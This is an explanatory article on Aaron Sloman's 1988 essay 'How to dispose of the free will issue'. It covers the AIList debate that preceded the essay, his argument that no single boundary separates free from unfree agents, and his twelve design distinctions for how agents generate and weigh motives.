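# Aaron Sloman's "How to dispose of the free will issue"

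## The free will question and the 1988 debate behind the essay

"How to dispose of the free will issue" is a short essay that the philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher Aaron Sloman posted to an online discussion on 1 June 1988. Sloman, then at the University of Sussex, had moved from mathematics to philosophy as a graduate student in 1959, and he helped develop the world's first academic programme in cognitive science, according to the University of Birmingham's *Professor receives prestigious award for research*. He claims that no single line separates agents with free will from agents without it, and that it is more useful to ask about the many ways of designing an agent's decision-making. By "agent" he means any system that behaves and has something like motives, whether an animal, a person or a machine.

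### The traditional question

Greek and Roman philosophers asked whether anyone can choose freely if earlier causes settle what happens. Medieval philosophers worried more about God's knowing in advance what each person would do, and the rise of modern science returned attention to causes. The philosopher Neil Levy tells this history in *Free Will* (2024) and gives the definition that most philosophers now start from: free will is the kind and degree of control people need over their actions to deserve blame or praise for them.

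The definition mentions responsibility because that is the main thing people would lose if nobody had free will. Philosophers mean a strong kind of responsibility, called basic desert, in which a person deserves blame regardless of the good or harm that blaming them would do. A judge needs a view on free will to jail a thief because he deserves it, but not to jail him only to deter other thieves. Levy points out that courts largely justify imprisonment by desert.

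Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Suppose a man pockets a wallet left on a café table. His decision is an event in his brain. If determinism is true, earlier events completely caused that decision, and still earlier events caused those, back to long before his birth, so he was always going to take the wallet. To leave it there, he would apparently have needed power over the distant past or the laws of nature, which nobody has.

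People who accept this reasoning are incompatibilists, which means they think free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody is free, while others conclude that determinism is false.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists object that the argument treats the laws of nature as if they physically restrained the thief. They say that threats, brainwashing and irresistible urges take away control, but ordinary causes do not. They must then explain what control is. In an influential account, the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza propose that an action is free if the mental mechanisms that caused it can recognise reasons and adjust behaviour to them. The theft would be free if, for example, seeing the owner come back would have made the thief leave the wallet alone. This account does not require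 a gap in the chain of causes. A reliable link between reasons and decisions is even desirable, and a deterministic mechanism could provide one. Sloman (1974) had gone further in *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism*, arguing that any coherent notion of free will depends on determinism.

Incompatibilists typically agree that a free agent must respond to reasons, but they deny that this is enough. They require that the thief could have left the wallet with every physical fact exactly as it was, not just that he would have left it if the owner had appeared. Some instead require him to be the source of his act in a way that a complete set of earlier causes would rule out. So the two sides can agree on everything that happened in the thief's brain and still disagree about whether he deserves punishment, and more brain science would not obviously settle the dispute.

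Ordinary opinion does not settle it either. Levy describes experiments in which Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to imagine a supercomputer that infallibly predicts every action. A strong majority said that a bank robber in that world acted of his own free will and was to blame. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked in the abstract whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible, and 86% gave the incompatibilist answer that no one could. When they described a man in the same universe who burns his family to death to be with his secretary, 72% held him responsible. One would expect such answers if the everyday notion of free will had no sharp boundary, which is roughly what Sloman suspects, but also if the notion were quite sharp and the wording of the question led people to misapply it. Researchers have not agreed on which answers are mistaken.

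### The argument on AIList and Usenet

AIList was an e-mail digest for people interested in AI. A moderator collected messages and sent them out in numbered batches, and many of the messages also appeared on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Contributors were already discussing free will by the end of April 1988. In AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #91* (1988), a contributor writing on 1 May responded to another's wish to learn how to "imbue silicon with consciousness, awareness, free will". Ken Laws, the moderator, was soon sending out whole issues on the subject. He sent AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #97* (1988) on 9 May, seventeen minutes after another free will issue. His successor, Nick Papadakis, devoted three more digests to the topic later that month.

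Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had complained on 30 April that people were discussing free will as though nobody in AI had taken it seriously. He referred them to his book *The Society of Mind*, where he claimed to have a good explanation of it. Brian Yamauchi quoted the book's claim that everything that happens, in brains as elsewhere, depends on fixed laws and random accidents, with no room for a third alternative. AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #95* (1988) contains the argument that followed. Tom Channic, of the University of Illinois, disagreed because he made decisions every day that seemed to him neither random nor wholly determined. He begged AI researchers not to talk impressionable students out of their free will. Keith Bettinger replied that nobody denies the experience, but that people can't learn what produces it just by having it. He added that Minsky makes a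 similar plea, because Minsky thinks the idea of free will is too deeply ingrained for people to deny or ignore.

Bettinger seems right that Channic could feel just as he does even if his brain were fully deterministic. But Minsky's passage rules out only a kind of freedom that requires something besides law and chance, and compatibilists don't think freedom requires that.

Other people on the list wanted something they could build or measure. Spencer Star, who held that free will requires an indeterministic world, asked for a "quantitative, repeatable, and unambiguous" test of whether a machine has it. Barry Kort replied by describing a machine that would use a system of values to rank the likely outcomes of its actions and toss a coin between options of equal value. Its values would change with experience, and it would start with a desire to survive and a desire for accurate maps and models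 of the world. Kort believed that nobody could distinguish this machine's behaviour from that of a being with free will.

John Cugini would have rejected this. He complained that people were confusing freedom of action with freedom of the will. If nobody stops him from buying chocolate ice cream rather than vanilla, his action is trivially free, but he wanted to know whether subtle constraints inside him made the choice of chocolate inevitable. He thought indeterminism was necessary for free will but not sufficient, since few people would say a robot has free will because it turns left or right according to a microscopic random event. By that standard Kort's machine lacks free will, because its values determine the choice whenever one option ranks highest, and a coin toss decides it otherwise.

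Laws joined the debate on the night of 9 May, in a message published in AIList Digest (1988), volume 7, issue 5. He called the sum of his current beliefs, desires and intentions his BDI state. He reasoned that his actions depend on that state, on outside circumstances and perhaps on some random variables, because there is nothing else they could depend on. The state itself came from his genes, his circumstances and perhaps chance. He argued that free will cannot mean willing an action against his BDI state, since the intention to do so would be part of the state, and that acting at random would only leave his will to chance. That left only the ability to do what the BDI state dictates, which Laws called the freedom to follow a program, "the antithesis of free will". He concluded that the term contradicts itself and that the discussion was meaningless.

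A compatibilist could accept most of this reasoning but would dispute the last step, where Laws assumes, without argument, that following one's own beliefs and desires is the opposite of freedom. Laws also noticed that a person's present thoughts and actions alter their later beliefs and desires, so people can set out to change their own character, as they do when they quit smoking. He thought the illusion of free will was strongest here, but still an illusion. This ability fits awkwardly with his conclusion, because an agent that has it differs in a real way from one that doesn't, whatever we call the difference. Sloman wanted people to study differences of this sort.

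Paul Gauthier denied that there is free will. In a message written on 13 May, which Papadakis put into AIList Digest (1988), volume 7, issue 6, he argued that the laws of physics bind everyone and that no one can lift a 2,000-tonne block of concrete with bare hands. A few lines later he partly took this back, saying that someone who never wants to do the impossible keeps "a sort of free will", since free will is being able to do whatever one wants to do. He then made it a matter of belief, so that anyone who thinks his choices are his own has free will even if someone else is secretly making them. Norman Stewart pointed out the next day that the concrete block is irrelevant. The worry is that physics may determine what people want as well as limiting what they can lift.

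Gauthier's message is the weakest of these as an argument, but it is a useful example because it contains three notions of free will that lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Sloman remarked in his essay that many people are tempted to begin "What I mean by free is" and then produce incompatible definitions. He may not have had Gauthier in mind, since he admitted he had not read the whole discussion.

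In the same issue, Cliff Joslyn, a systems scientist at Binghamton, tried to get rid of the yes-or-no question by making freedom a matter of degree. He argued that absolute freedom is impossible and absolute determinism is physically impossible, so every real system is relatively free and relatively determined, and people are more free than cats or snails. This view is fairly close to Sloman's, but Joslyn ranks agents on a single scale, whereas Sloman thinks they differ in many separate respects.

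Two days before Sloman posted, Drew McDermott of Yale sent the list a long message defending a theory he had posted there earlier (AIList Digest, 1988, volume 7, issue 14). He wanted to keep to AI and ask how one would tell an agent with free will from one without it. He put determinism aside because he thought quantum mechanics made it very unlikely, and he suspected that people's real worry is that someone could know their decisions beforehand.

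McDermott's own answer uses the example of a robot, R, next to a bomb. If R sees another robot there, it may reason that the other robot knows about bombs, has time to get away and will therefore come to no harm. If R reasons the same way about itself, and so does nothing, it has made a mistake, because its safety depends on a decision it has yet to make. An agent must therefore leave itself out of its causal predictions while it is deciding, and he held that any system that realises this has free will. A program that schedules a warehouse's shipments would have a rudimentary form of free will, and would have the full-blown form once it noticed the difference between the boxes that others will move and those whose movements depend on its own decisions.

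McDermott's proposal is probably the most careful in the thread. It also depends on what Sloman calls assumption (A) and rejects, the belief that there is a well-defined distinction between systems whose choices are free and systems whose choices are not. McDermott accepted that a system could be free without being conscious or moral, so his warehouse program could have full-blown free will even though nobody would think it deserved blame for a late delivery. His theory therefore doesn't help us decide whether the café thief deserves punishment.

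By then some readers had tired of the thread. John Nagle was open to speculation, and had said in the 9 May AIList Digest that he was building robots with mechanisms for fear and pain, which would respond to punishment. But on 31 May he asked whether the thread could move to the Usenet group talk.philosophy, saying it had lost all relevance to anything that people in AI were likely to implement in the next twenty years or so.

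### From posting to print

Sloman posted the next evening. He explained that he had not meant to contribute but a colleague had encouraged him, and he closed by wondering whether to send the message. The essay reached Usenet readers first, and Herman Rubin, a statistician at Purdue University, had written a reply by 8 June. Papadakis then included the essay in AIList Digest (1988), volume 7, issue 26, dated 10 June.

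The essay later appeared in print in *AISB Quarterly*, the magazine of the British-based Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. PhilArchive lists *How to dispose of the free will issue* (1993) in number 82, pages 31 and 32. Sloman had moved from Sussex to the University of Birmingham in 1991. He may have revised the text for the magazine. The posting runs to roughly 1,500 words, which could fit on two magazine pages without heavy cuts, but he could still have made smaller changes. Birmingham's web server also hosted a PDF of the essay, and a McGraw-Hill textbook site directed students to it but gave Sloman's affiliation as the "University of Binghamton".

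## How Sloman replaces one question with many

Sloman begins the essay by saying that technical developments can sometimes dissolve an old philosophical problem, which means showing that the question rests on a mistake and needs no answer. He thinks AI can now do this for free will. The argument he gives in AIList Digest has five steps:

1. Most discussion of free will rests on assumption (A), the belief in a well-defined line between free and unfree agents.
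2. People do say they acted "of my own free will", but they only mean that certain influences were absent. They are not stating a metaphysical truth about human freedom.
3. Anyone who examines possible designs for intelligent agents in great detail finds many smaller distinctions, and no single one that fits (A). So (A) is false.
4. Each smaller distinction expresses some aspect of the ordinary contrast between free and unfree, so each defines its own notion of freedom: free(1), free(2), free(3) and so on.
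5. If an agent is free(i) but not free(j), where i and j are two different distinctions, then the question of whether it is really free has no answer.

He concludes that free will is a "non-issue" and that people should study the designs instead.

Sloman's example for step 2 is the question "Did you go of your own free will or did she make you go?" Someone who answers that he went of his own free will is denying that she forced him, not that his going had causes or that some mechanism in his brain produced it. The café thief could truthfully say that nobody made him take the wallet, and a determinist could agree.

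Sloman needs this step because readers might otherwise assume that a phrase everyone understands must name something real, which philosophers only have to find. People also use the everyday phrase to distinguish between actions, whereas (A) is about a distinction between agents. A woman might visit her mother willingly one week and under pressure the next, with no change in how her mind works. So the phrase can be clear even if (A) is false.

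Some compatibilists would stop there and say that acting freely is just acting without coercion. Sloman goes on because he thinks there is a deeper technical question behind the debate, about what kinds of agent are possible and how an agent's design affects what determines its actions. He gives twelve examples of design distinctions, such as whether an agent can compare several motives at once. Each corresponds to a decision a robot engineer might have to make, and he thinks evolution probably tried more than one option in many cases.

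Step 3 is the most important, and Sloman mostly asserts it rather than proving it. Even if none of his twelve distinctions fits (A), one he didn't list might. He also says that building models of most of the alternatives would require significant advances in AI, so in 1988 nobody could have examined working versions of most of these designs.

Step 3 has another problem. Anyone can make a well-defined boundary by combining items on the list, for example by calling an agent free if and only if it has three particular features. So Sloman must mean that there are a great many possible lines and the ordinary concept doesn't determine which one is right, not that it is impossible to draw one. Twelve independent yes-or-no distinctions would give 2^12 = 4,096 kinds of agent, which could be sorted into free and unfree in 2^4096 ways, a number with more than 1,200 digits. These figures are only an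 illustration, because Sloman's distinctions overlap and some have more than two sides. Most of the sortings would be silly, but a defender of (A) would still have to explain why one of the many sensible ones is correct.

A smaller difficulty with step 4 is that a distinction can define a notion of freedom only if one side of it counts as free. The free side seems easy to identify when one agent can inspect and change its own motives and another's motives change as an uncontrolled side effect, as in addiction. It is much less obvious when one agent resolves its conflicts by something like a vote and another uses qualitative rules, and Sloman doesn't say which of those is free. This probably doesn't damage the argument, since step 5 needs only two notions of freedom for which an agent can be free in one sense but not the other.

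### The comparison with life

Sloman compares asking what separates free from unfree agents with asking what separates living from non-living things. He says the question about life is "(perhaps) OK" for someone contrasting trees, mice and people with stones, rivers and clouds, but it stops being useful once we consider viruses, complex molecules and other things that could exist in theory. A virus has genes and evolves, but it can't reproduce without the machinery of a cell it has infected. In Sloman's view, the everyday concept of life isn't rich or precise enough to classify every such case. Two biologists could agree about everything a virus does and still disagree about whether to call it alive.

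Sloman accepts that biologists can define a new, precise concept and call it "life". They could require a metabolism, which would exclude viruses, or require only evolution by natural selection, which would include them. Either definition might be useful in research. But he says a new definition doesn't answer the old question of exactly where the boundary between living and nonliving things lies, which he considers unanswerable.

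Presumably AI researchers may do the same with "free will". McDermott's proposal about agents that leave themselves out of their own predictions could supply such a technical concept. Sloman would object only if McDermott claimed to have found the boundary that people had been asking about.

### Does it follow that there is no question?

The comparison with life also suggests an objection. Viruses are hard to classify, but nobody thinks this makes it impossible to say whether mice are alive. Sloman says that anyone who wonders whether human beings are free wants to be placed on one side of a line that nobody has specified. But if human beings are as clear an example of free agents as mice are of living things, then they are free, no matter how many robots and insects are borderline.

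Step 5 doesn't rule this out, because it only covers agents that are free in one sense and unfree in another. Sloman could reply that human beings are such agents. Puberty changes what people want whether they like it or not, and addicts often can't control how their desires develop. But a mixture of features doesn't always make a case unclear. Mules, for example, are almost always sterile but obviously alive. Similarly, an agent might lack one or two kinds of freedom and still clearly be free, so step 5 is too strong as Sloman states it.

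Sloman gives a better version in a later paper, *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), where he argues that many of our mental concepts are cluster concepts. A cluster concept refers to an ill-defined collection of abilities, with no agreed subset that is necessary or sufficient for the concept to apply. He notes that the idea is old and can be found in Ludwig Wittgenstein and Friedrich Waismann, among others. His example is a person with brain damage who has lost some of the abilities involved in interpreting language. Everyone will agree that the person understands language if all of these abilities are intact, and that he doesn't if all of them are gone. For many cases in between there may be no answer, because nobody has ever needed to decide which abilities are enough.

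The paper doesn't discuss free will, but the account extends to it easily. There would be clear cases at both ends, perhaps a thermostat and a healthy adult choosing what to have for lunch, and no answer for many agents in between. This is a good reply to the complaint that Sloman has overlooked clear cases, but accepting it means giving up part of what he claimed in 1988. It implies that we may often be unable to say whether a toddler, a dog or McDermott's warehouse program has free will, but it doesn't imply this about ordinary adults.

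Nobody seriously doubts that mice are alive, but many philosophers doubt that any human has free will, usually because of determinism. So they would not accept a healthy adult as a clear case of free will, and the theory of cluster concepts gives them no reason to.

Sloman thinks many small jumps separate the possible kinds of mind, so he rejects the attempt to avoid the free will problem by treating freedom as a matter of degree, as Joslyn did on AIList. By 1984 he was already describing the possible kinds of mind as neither a continuum nor a simple division in two. In the 2002 paper he says that people often assume there is a continuum after failing to find one big dividing line. Genes can't vary continuously, there have been only finitely many generations, and a working program can't contain half of a conditional instruction. He accepts that some quantities in a mind can vary smoothly,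 but an agent either has a given mechanism or lacks it. If he is right, two agents may each have a mechanism that the other lacks, so there may be no fact about which of them is freer overall. Borderline cases of free will would therefore differ from borderline cases of tallness, where everyone can at least agree on who is taller.

One distinction could still turn out to matter more than all the others. Sloman says that arguing over whether a brain-damaged person really understands may be as silly as arguing over whether an isotope of carbon is really carbon. The example works against him, because chemists can answer the question about carbon. They define an element by the number of protons in its nucleus, so carbon-14 is carbon. After studying the many differences between atoms, they chose the number of protons because it largely determines how an atom behaves chemically.

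Sloman warns that the analogy between matter and minds is only partial, because all matter has the same underlying architecture, while different kinds of minds have different ones. A distinction that is very informative about adult humans may not apply to an insect. Researchers are therefore less likely to find one distinction that does for minds what the number of protons does for atoms, though they still might.

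A distinction can also matter more because of what people want to use it for. Sloman points out that mathematicians find it useful to count a circle as an ellipse and wheel-makers don't. He says we may want to make our mental concepts more precise for scientific, philosophical or legal purposes, and that these may require different boundaries. Most philosophers of free will have already stated a purpose, since the usual definition, which Levy gives, ties free will to blame and praise. Sloman could say that they have introduced a new technical concept, like the biologists with their definition of life, but the philosophers could reply that they meant this by "free will" all along.

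Sloman infers from the lack of a single boundary between free and unfree agents that there is no question of whether an agent is really free. This seems sound when someone asks that about a borderline agent and can't say what depends on the answer, but it is much weaker when they can.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", started from premises similar to Sloman's but kept the question of free will. McCarthy (2000) wrote that free will is "not an all-or-nothing thing" and that some agents have more of it than others, or different kinds of it. He thought that human free will evolved and that engineers will have to design something similar into useful robots. He and Sloman recommend much the same research, but McCarthy was happy to say that one agent has more free will than another, while Sloman would probably ask which kind of free will he meant.

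### The same method in Sloman's later work

Sloman later treated other mental concepts in the same way. He first describes an architecture, then works out which states it makes possible, and finally asks which animals or machines have that architecture. The 2002 paper does this for emotions, using an architecture with three layers. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to whatever triggers them. Deliberative mechanisms let the agent consider what would happen if it did something. A third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and partly controls the agent's other mental processes.

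Many kinds of fear need only the reactive layer. Apprehension also needs the deliberative layer, because the agent has to represent something that hasn't happened yet. Grief and humiliation involve a partial loss of control over one's own thoughts, so only an agent with meta-management can have them. If insects have only reactive mechanisms, as Sloman suspects, they can have those kinds of fear but not apprehension, grief or humiliation. Researchers can then ask which layers insects have instead of whether they have emotions. Sloman admits that this is hard to find out, since neither an animal's behaviour nor its physical structure will always reveal its architecture.

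This uses the method more convincingly than the 1988 essay, which lists distinctions without describing an architecture that connects them. Here Sloman explains why each emotion requires a particular layer. He is also gentler with ordinary language, saying that a good theory should extend and refine our existing concepts "rather than replacing or eliminating them". This is somewhat surprising, given that he wanted to dispose of free will.

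Sloman was harsher about the noun "consciousness". In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he argues that it is so ill-defined that it is worthless in science, although the adjective "conscious" is useful in medicine and ordinary conversation. This resembles step 2 of the free will argument. His example is a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs. Most people would say that anyone who sees things is conscious and that anyone asleep is unconscious, but the sleepwalker is asleep and must have seen the door handle.

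Sloman recommends replacing questions about consciousness with "a whole battery of questions" about the abilities of animals and machines with different designs. He imagines a mathematician without a body, who gets excited when a proof is nearly finished and anxious when it begins to look flawed. He would say that this being's design allows consciousness of types C88 and C93 and emotions of types E22 and E33, rather than argue about whether it is really conscious. The numbers are invented, but they serve the same purpose as free(1) and free(2). He says that this approach had already helped to clarify the concept of free will, and that consciousness is more complicated.

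The philosopher Catherine Legg was broadly sympathetic. In *Engineering Philosophy*, a commentary on the 2010 paper, she compares the method to working out the possible designs for a coffee-maker. An engineer has to build some machines and taste the coffee, and in doing so may arrive at concepts, such as espresso, that nobody could have anticipated. On this view, Sloman's twelve distinctions are a first guess that researchers should expect to revise as they build more agents.

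She also mentions that people might quarrel with the "spurious discreteness" of the numbered kinds of consciousness. The same complaint applies to free(1), free(2) and free(3). Sloman says that many of his distinctions are imprecise and that some would split into smaller ones on closer analysis, so the number of kinds of freedom depends on how finely someone divides them. His argument against (A) is unaffected, because it requires only that there be more than one kind. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count an agent's kinds of freedom, since splitting one distinction into three would change the total even if the agent stayed the same.

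## How to apply the twelve design distinctions to an agent

To apply Sloman's list to an agent, we have to ask what produces its motives and what happens when two of them conflict. He calls mechanisms that produce motives "motive generators" and those that weigh or rank competing motives "motive comparators". Thirst is a motive generator because it produces a motive to drink whenever the body is short of water. If a thirsty woman is about to miss her train, a motive comparator determines whether she stops to buy a drink.

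The essay refers readers to two earlier papers for the details. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, something may trigger a motive generator and disturb what the agent was doing in response to its other motives. Sloman (1990) said he elaborated this argument a little in the other paper, "Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions" (1987).

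*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) builds on the 1987 paper and describes a program that Luc Beaudoin was writing to test its ideas. A robot nursemaid has to keep robot babies from falling into ditches, running out of battery or hitting one another when they get crowded. It stays outside the nursery and relies on simple robot nannies, which report problems and carry out its instructions. The reports give the nursemaid more goals than it can deal with. Each goal has a level of insistence, which is a quick, rough measure of how important and urgent it is, and a filter can keep out the less insistent goals while the nursemaid is busy with something more important. If a goal gets through, the nursemaid may assess its importance and urgency more carefully, along with what it would take to achieve and whether this is a good moment for it.

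An agent may not act on a motive because its comparator ranks another motive as more important, or because its filter blocks the motive before it reaches the comparator. An agent with an excellent comparator could therefore still neglect an important goal if its filter wrongly blocks that goal.

Sloman gives the twelve distinctions as a single list, but they fall fairly naturally into four groups of three.

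### Where motives come from

Some agents derive all their motives from one top-level goal, while others have several independent generators of motives. Sloman's example of a top-level goal is "win this game". A chess program with this goal may try to protect its queen, but only because losing the queen would make it more likely to lose the game. His examples of independent generators are thirst, sex, curiosity, political ambition and aesthetic preferences.

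Beaudoin and Sloman say that people have several independent motive generators, so no single goal can explain everything they do. Expected enjoyment could be the single reason people drink, run for office and visit galleries only if their minds had a mechanism that predicts enjoyment and derives the other motives from that prediction. A thirsty newborn presumably drinks without predicting anything.

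Agents also differ in which of their parts can set goals. In a strict hierarchy, one executive process at the top generates every goal, and the systems below it only receive them. In other agents, subsystems can also generate goals. Sloman mentions that they may be able to pursue their own goals only when these don't conflict with their superiors' goals, or may sometimes be able to override their superiors. Beaudoin and Sloman treat the nannies in the nursery as part of the nursemaid's senses and limbs, so the whole staff is one agent. The nursery suggests a further version, in which the lower parts can raise a new goal but mostly leave the decision to the top.

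The remaining distinction in this group is about whose well-being counts. An engineer could design a system to decide by what is best for its own well-being and survival, or could build in mechanisms that make it consider others. Sloman thinks humans and many other animals have such mechanisms, and gives sympathy and parents' reactions to their offspring as examples. A mother with these mechanisms doesn't have to work out what she will gain by feeding her baby.

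### How an agent settles conflicts between motives

Some agents can store and compare several motives at once, while others can have only one at a time. An agent that has only one never has to settle a conflict between motives, but it also can't give something up for the sake of something better.

An agent with several motives may not weigh them. Sloman contrasts agents that assess the merits of inconsistent motives and decide which to act on with agents that always act on their newest motive. He tentatively suggests that very young children and some animals are of the second kind. A toddler crossing the room to get a ball may see the cat and forget about the ball. Sloman also allows that an agent may assess its motives and act on none of them. The nursemaid's filter complicates the contrast, since an agent with a filter can ignore its newest motive without assessing that motive's merits.

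Among agents that do weigh their motives, some use numbers or something like a vote, and others use qualitative rules that are partly innate and partly learned. Suppose a man has to choose between a run and a friend's party. The run scores 8 for his health and 2 for his friendships, and the party scores 1 and 7. If he adds the scores, the run wins by 10 to 8. If friendship counts double, the party wins by 15 to 12. An agent that adds scores therefore needs to set how much friendship counts relative to health. An agent with rules could avoid this, for example by always keeping promises to friends unless it is ill.

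Beaudoin and Sloman argue that people often have no such exchange rate. They describe a committee member who opposes any proposal that discriminates on irrelevant grounds. Someone could represent this norm with an enormous or infinite value, but they point out that he can follow it without giving it a number. They also say that a single scale would make people's preferences transitive (anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C), and that real preferences aren't transitive. This is good evidence against a single fixed scale, but it doesn't show that people use rules, because a numerical system would also produce intransitive choices if its weights changed with the circumstances.

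### What can change the generators and comparators

Experience changes the motive generators and comparators of some agents. In others they stay the same for life, as Sloman presumes is true of many animals. An agent can learn without these changes. A rat that learns its way through a maze has found a new way to get food, but it may still want what it wanted before, whereas a person who comes to love opera has acquired a new source of motives.

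Genes can also change what an agent wants. Sloman contrasts agents whose generators and comparators change partly because of genetically determined factors, as at puberty, with agents in which these change only through interactions with the environment and inferences from them. Such genetic changes fit neither side of the previous distinction, "modified by experience" or "fixed for life". For example, a stag's generator changes when its interest in mating returns every autumn, but the change needn't come from anything the stag has learned.

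Sloman also describes agents whose design makes their generators and comparators change in response to the likes and dislikes, or the approval and disapproval, of others. He contrasts them with agents influenced only by how things affect them. This distinction is hard to apply because approval usually affects the agent who receives it. A dog may behave well because its owner's approval has always led to food. Sloman probably means that approval or disapproval can influence some agents apart from its other effects on them, as when a child grows ashamed of lying because her father dislikes it, even though he has never punished her.

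### What an agent knows and can alter about itself

Some agents can examine, analyse and change their own generators and comparators. In others, these mechanisms change only as uncontrolled side effects of something else, as in Sloman's examples of addiction and habituation. He adds that a similar distinction applies to motives themselves. An agent can recognise a motive without knowing what generates it, as when a man knows that he wants a cigarette but has no idea what makes him want one.

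Sloman also distinguishes agents by whether they can extend their methods of dealing with their environment and the formalisms they use to think about it. A formalism is a system for representing things, such as a language, a kind of map or algebra. He thinks humans can make these extensions and most other animals probably can't. The distinction seems relevant to free will because an agent can only want what it can represent. Someone with no concept of interest, for example, can't want to reduce the compound interest on a debt.

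The last item on the list is a family of distinctions about how much agents know of their own states and how much they can change. Sloman points out that storing something in a write-protected area is different from having no mechanism for changing stored information at all. Suppose two robots can't change their goal of recharging their batteries. The first can rewrite all its other goals, but its designers have locked this one. The second has no mechanism for rewriting any goal. They may behave identically when their batteries run low, but an engineer could make the first robot's goal changeable by removing the lock and would have to redesign the second.

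### Four agents compared

The table below applies six of the distinctions to four agents. The game program's only goal is to win, and it adjusts the weight of subgoals, such as protecting its pieces, based on how its earlier games went. The animal is a bird with hunger, fear and an urge to feed its chicks, none of which changes during its life. Both adults smoke. One is addicted, and the other has worked out what triggers her craving and can get rid of it. Entries marked with an asterisk follow examples in Sloman's essay, and the others are illustrations.

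| | Game program | Bird | Addicted smoker | Smoker who can revise the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has several independent sources of motives | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience can change its generators or comparators | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Has built-in concern for others | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| Others' approval can change its generators or comparators | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can extend its formalisms | No | No* | Yes* | Yes* |
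| Can examine and change its own generators | No | No | Not for smoking* | Yes |

The entry for the addicted smoker needs the qualification because Sloman's distinction is about whole agents, while his example concerns only one part of her mind. She can't control how her craving for cigarettes develops, but she may have deliberately taught herself to like vegetables.

The entry also doesn't mean she can't refuse a cigarette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, addiction fairly clearly doesn't typically involve desires too strong to resist. It cites the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who observes that people with addictions respond to incentives, both when they take drugs and when they hold back. This is compatible with Sloman's example, because a smoker who will go without cigarettes for a day for £100 has some control over what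 she does, even if she has none over how much she wants to smoke.

Filling in such a table for a real agent is much harder, because its entries describe mechanisms and people mostly observe behaviour. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) says that behaviour, introspection and brain studies give no direct insight into most of what happens inside a human mind. Access to a machine's insides doesn't always help either. He mentions researchers who evolved neural networks to control robots and sometimes got networks that worked but seemed impossible to understand. A person's entries may also change over time, since he thinks learning and development can alter the architecture.

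### Why the agents cannot all be ranked

The smoker who can revise her habit has every capacity in the table that the addicted smoker has, and one more, so it is reasonable to rank her higher, at least on these six distinctions. Whether this difference affects how much blame either smoker deserves is a separate question.

The game program and the bird can't be ranked in this way. Experience can change how the program weighs its subgoals, but not how the bird weighs its drives. The bird has several independent drives and cares for its chicks, and the program does neither. Counting the yeses would put the bird ahead two to one, but this treats every row as equally important, and a different choice of rows could change the result. There is no agreed way to weigh being able to learn against having several drives, just as there was none for the run and the party. Sloman says in the 1996 paper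 that comparing architectures generally produces "an analysis of trade-offs", often along several dimensions, rather than a yes or a no.

In *Assessing Machine Volition*, George Chadderdon proposes ranking agents on a single scale of volition, which he defines as the capacity for adaptive decision-making. The scale has four levels, each including the features of those below it. A researcher tests an animal or machine one level at a time, and it must pass all the earlier tests to reach a given level. Chadderdon accepts that volition has more than one dimension, but he wants a scale that lets AI researchers compare their machines with animals and measure their progress.

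A single scale could work quite well for animals if evolution mostly added new mechanisms on top of old ones, as Chadderdon thinks it did in the brains of mammals. Engineers don't have to build things in that order. The game program learns how to weigh its subgoals without ever having had a drive like hunger. A scale would therefore place the bird above the program if it tested for several drives before this sort of learning, and below it if the order of the tests were reversed.

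### Which side is freer?

A "yes" in the table means only that an agent has a feature, which may or may not make the agent freer. For example, if a person is sensitive to approval, other people's opinions can change what he wants, so a cult or a group of school friends can make him want things that are bad for him. An agent without this sensitivity seems freer because it is safe from that kind of influence, but it also can't come to care about something because the people it respects care about it. Criticism will change its motives only if something else pleasant or unpleasant comes with it, and anyone who controls its rewards can still control what it wants.

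Puberty is similarly hard to classify. Nobody chooses the changes it brings, so they seem to restrict freedom. But if only the environment could change an agent's motives, the agent would be more vulnerable to whoever arranged its environment. Built-in concern for others is also hard to classify. A father who can't help caring about his daughter didn't choose that motive, but few people would say he'd be freer if he cared only about himself.

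Some features on Sloman's list clearly seem to make an agent freer, such as being able to change its own generators, or to weigh its motives instead of always following the newest one. Others merely make it a different sort of agent. An engineer would want to know about both, but someone asking how free an agent is would have to decide which features count, and the list doesn't help with that.

### How many profiles are there?

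The twelve distinctions would give 4,096 profiles only if they were independent, and allowing for the more obvious overlaps reduces the number considerably:

- An agent with one motive at a time has nothing to weigh, and an agent that always follows its newest motive uses neither votes nor learned rules. The three distinctions about conflict therefore allow four combinations, not eight.
- If an agent's subsystems can generate independent goals, it must have several sources of motives. These two distinctions allow three combinations, not four.
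- If an agent's generators and comparators never change, it makes no sense to ask whether genes, approval or the agent's own scrutiny changes them. The four distinctions concerned with such changes allow nine combinations, not sixteen.
- The other three distinctions, about concern for others, new formalisms and self-knowledge, allow eight combinations if they are independent.

That gives 4 × 3 × 9 × 8 = 864 profiles, but splitting Sloman's distinctions more finely raises the number again. Counting his two versions of independent subsystems separately gives the second item four combinations instead of three, for a total of 1,152. Self-knowledge would divide into many more cases, and he doesn't say how many, so the true number is unknown.

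## Whether the question has been disposed of: reactions, objections and replies

Sloman wanted people to stop asking whether agents are free and to study how different agents work. His first readers mostly did neither.

### What readers made of the essay

Dan Suthers, of the University of Massachusetts, was the exception. On 15 June 1988 he posted a message headed "Why I hope Aaron HAS disposed of the Free Will issue" (AIList Digest, volume 7, issue 37). He thought discussions of free will never ended because people argued about their conclusions without stating their assumptions. In his view, Sloman had found the practical reason for the lack of progress, which was that the general concept of free will corresponds to nothing in the decisions people make when they build a model of behaviour. He asked anyone who wanted to carry on to show, with examples, how their position would change what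 AI researchers do.

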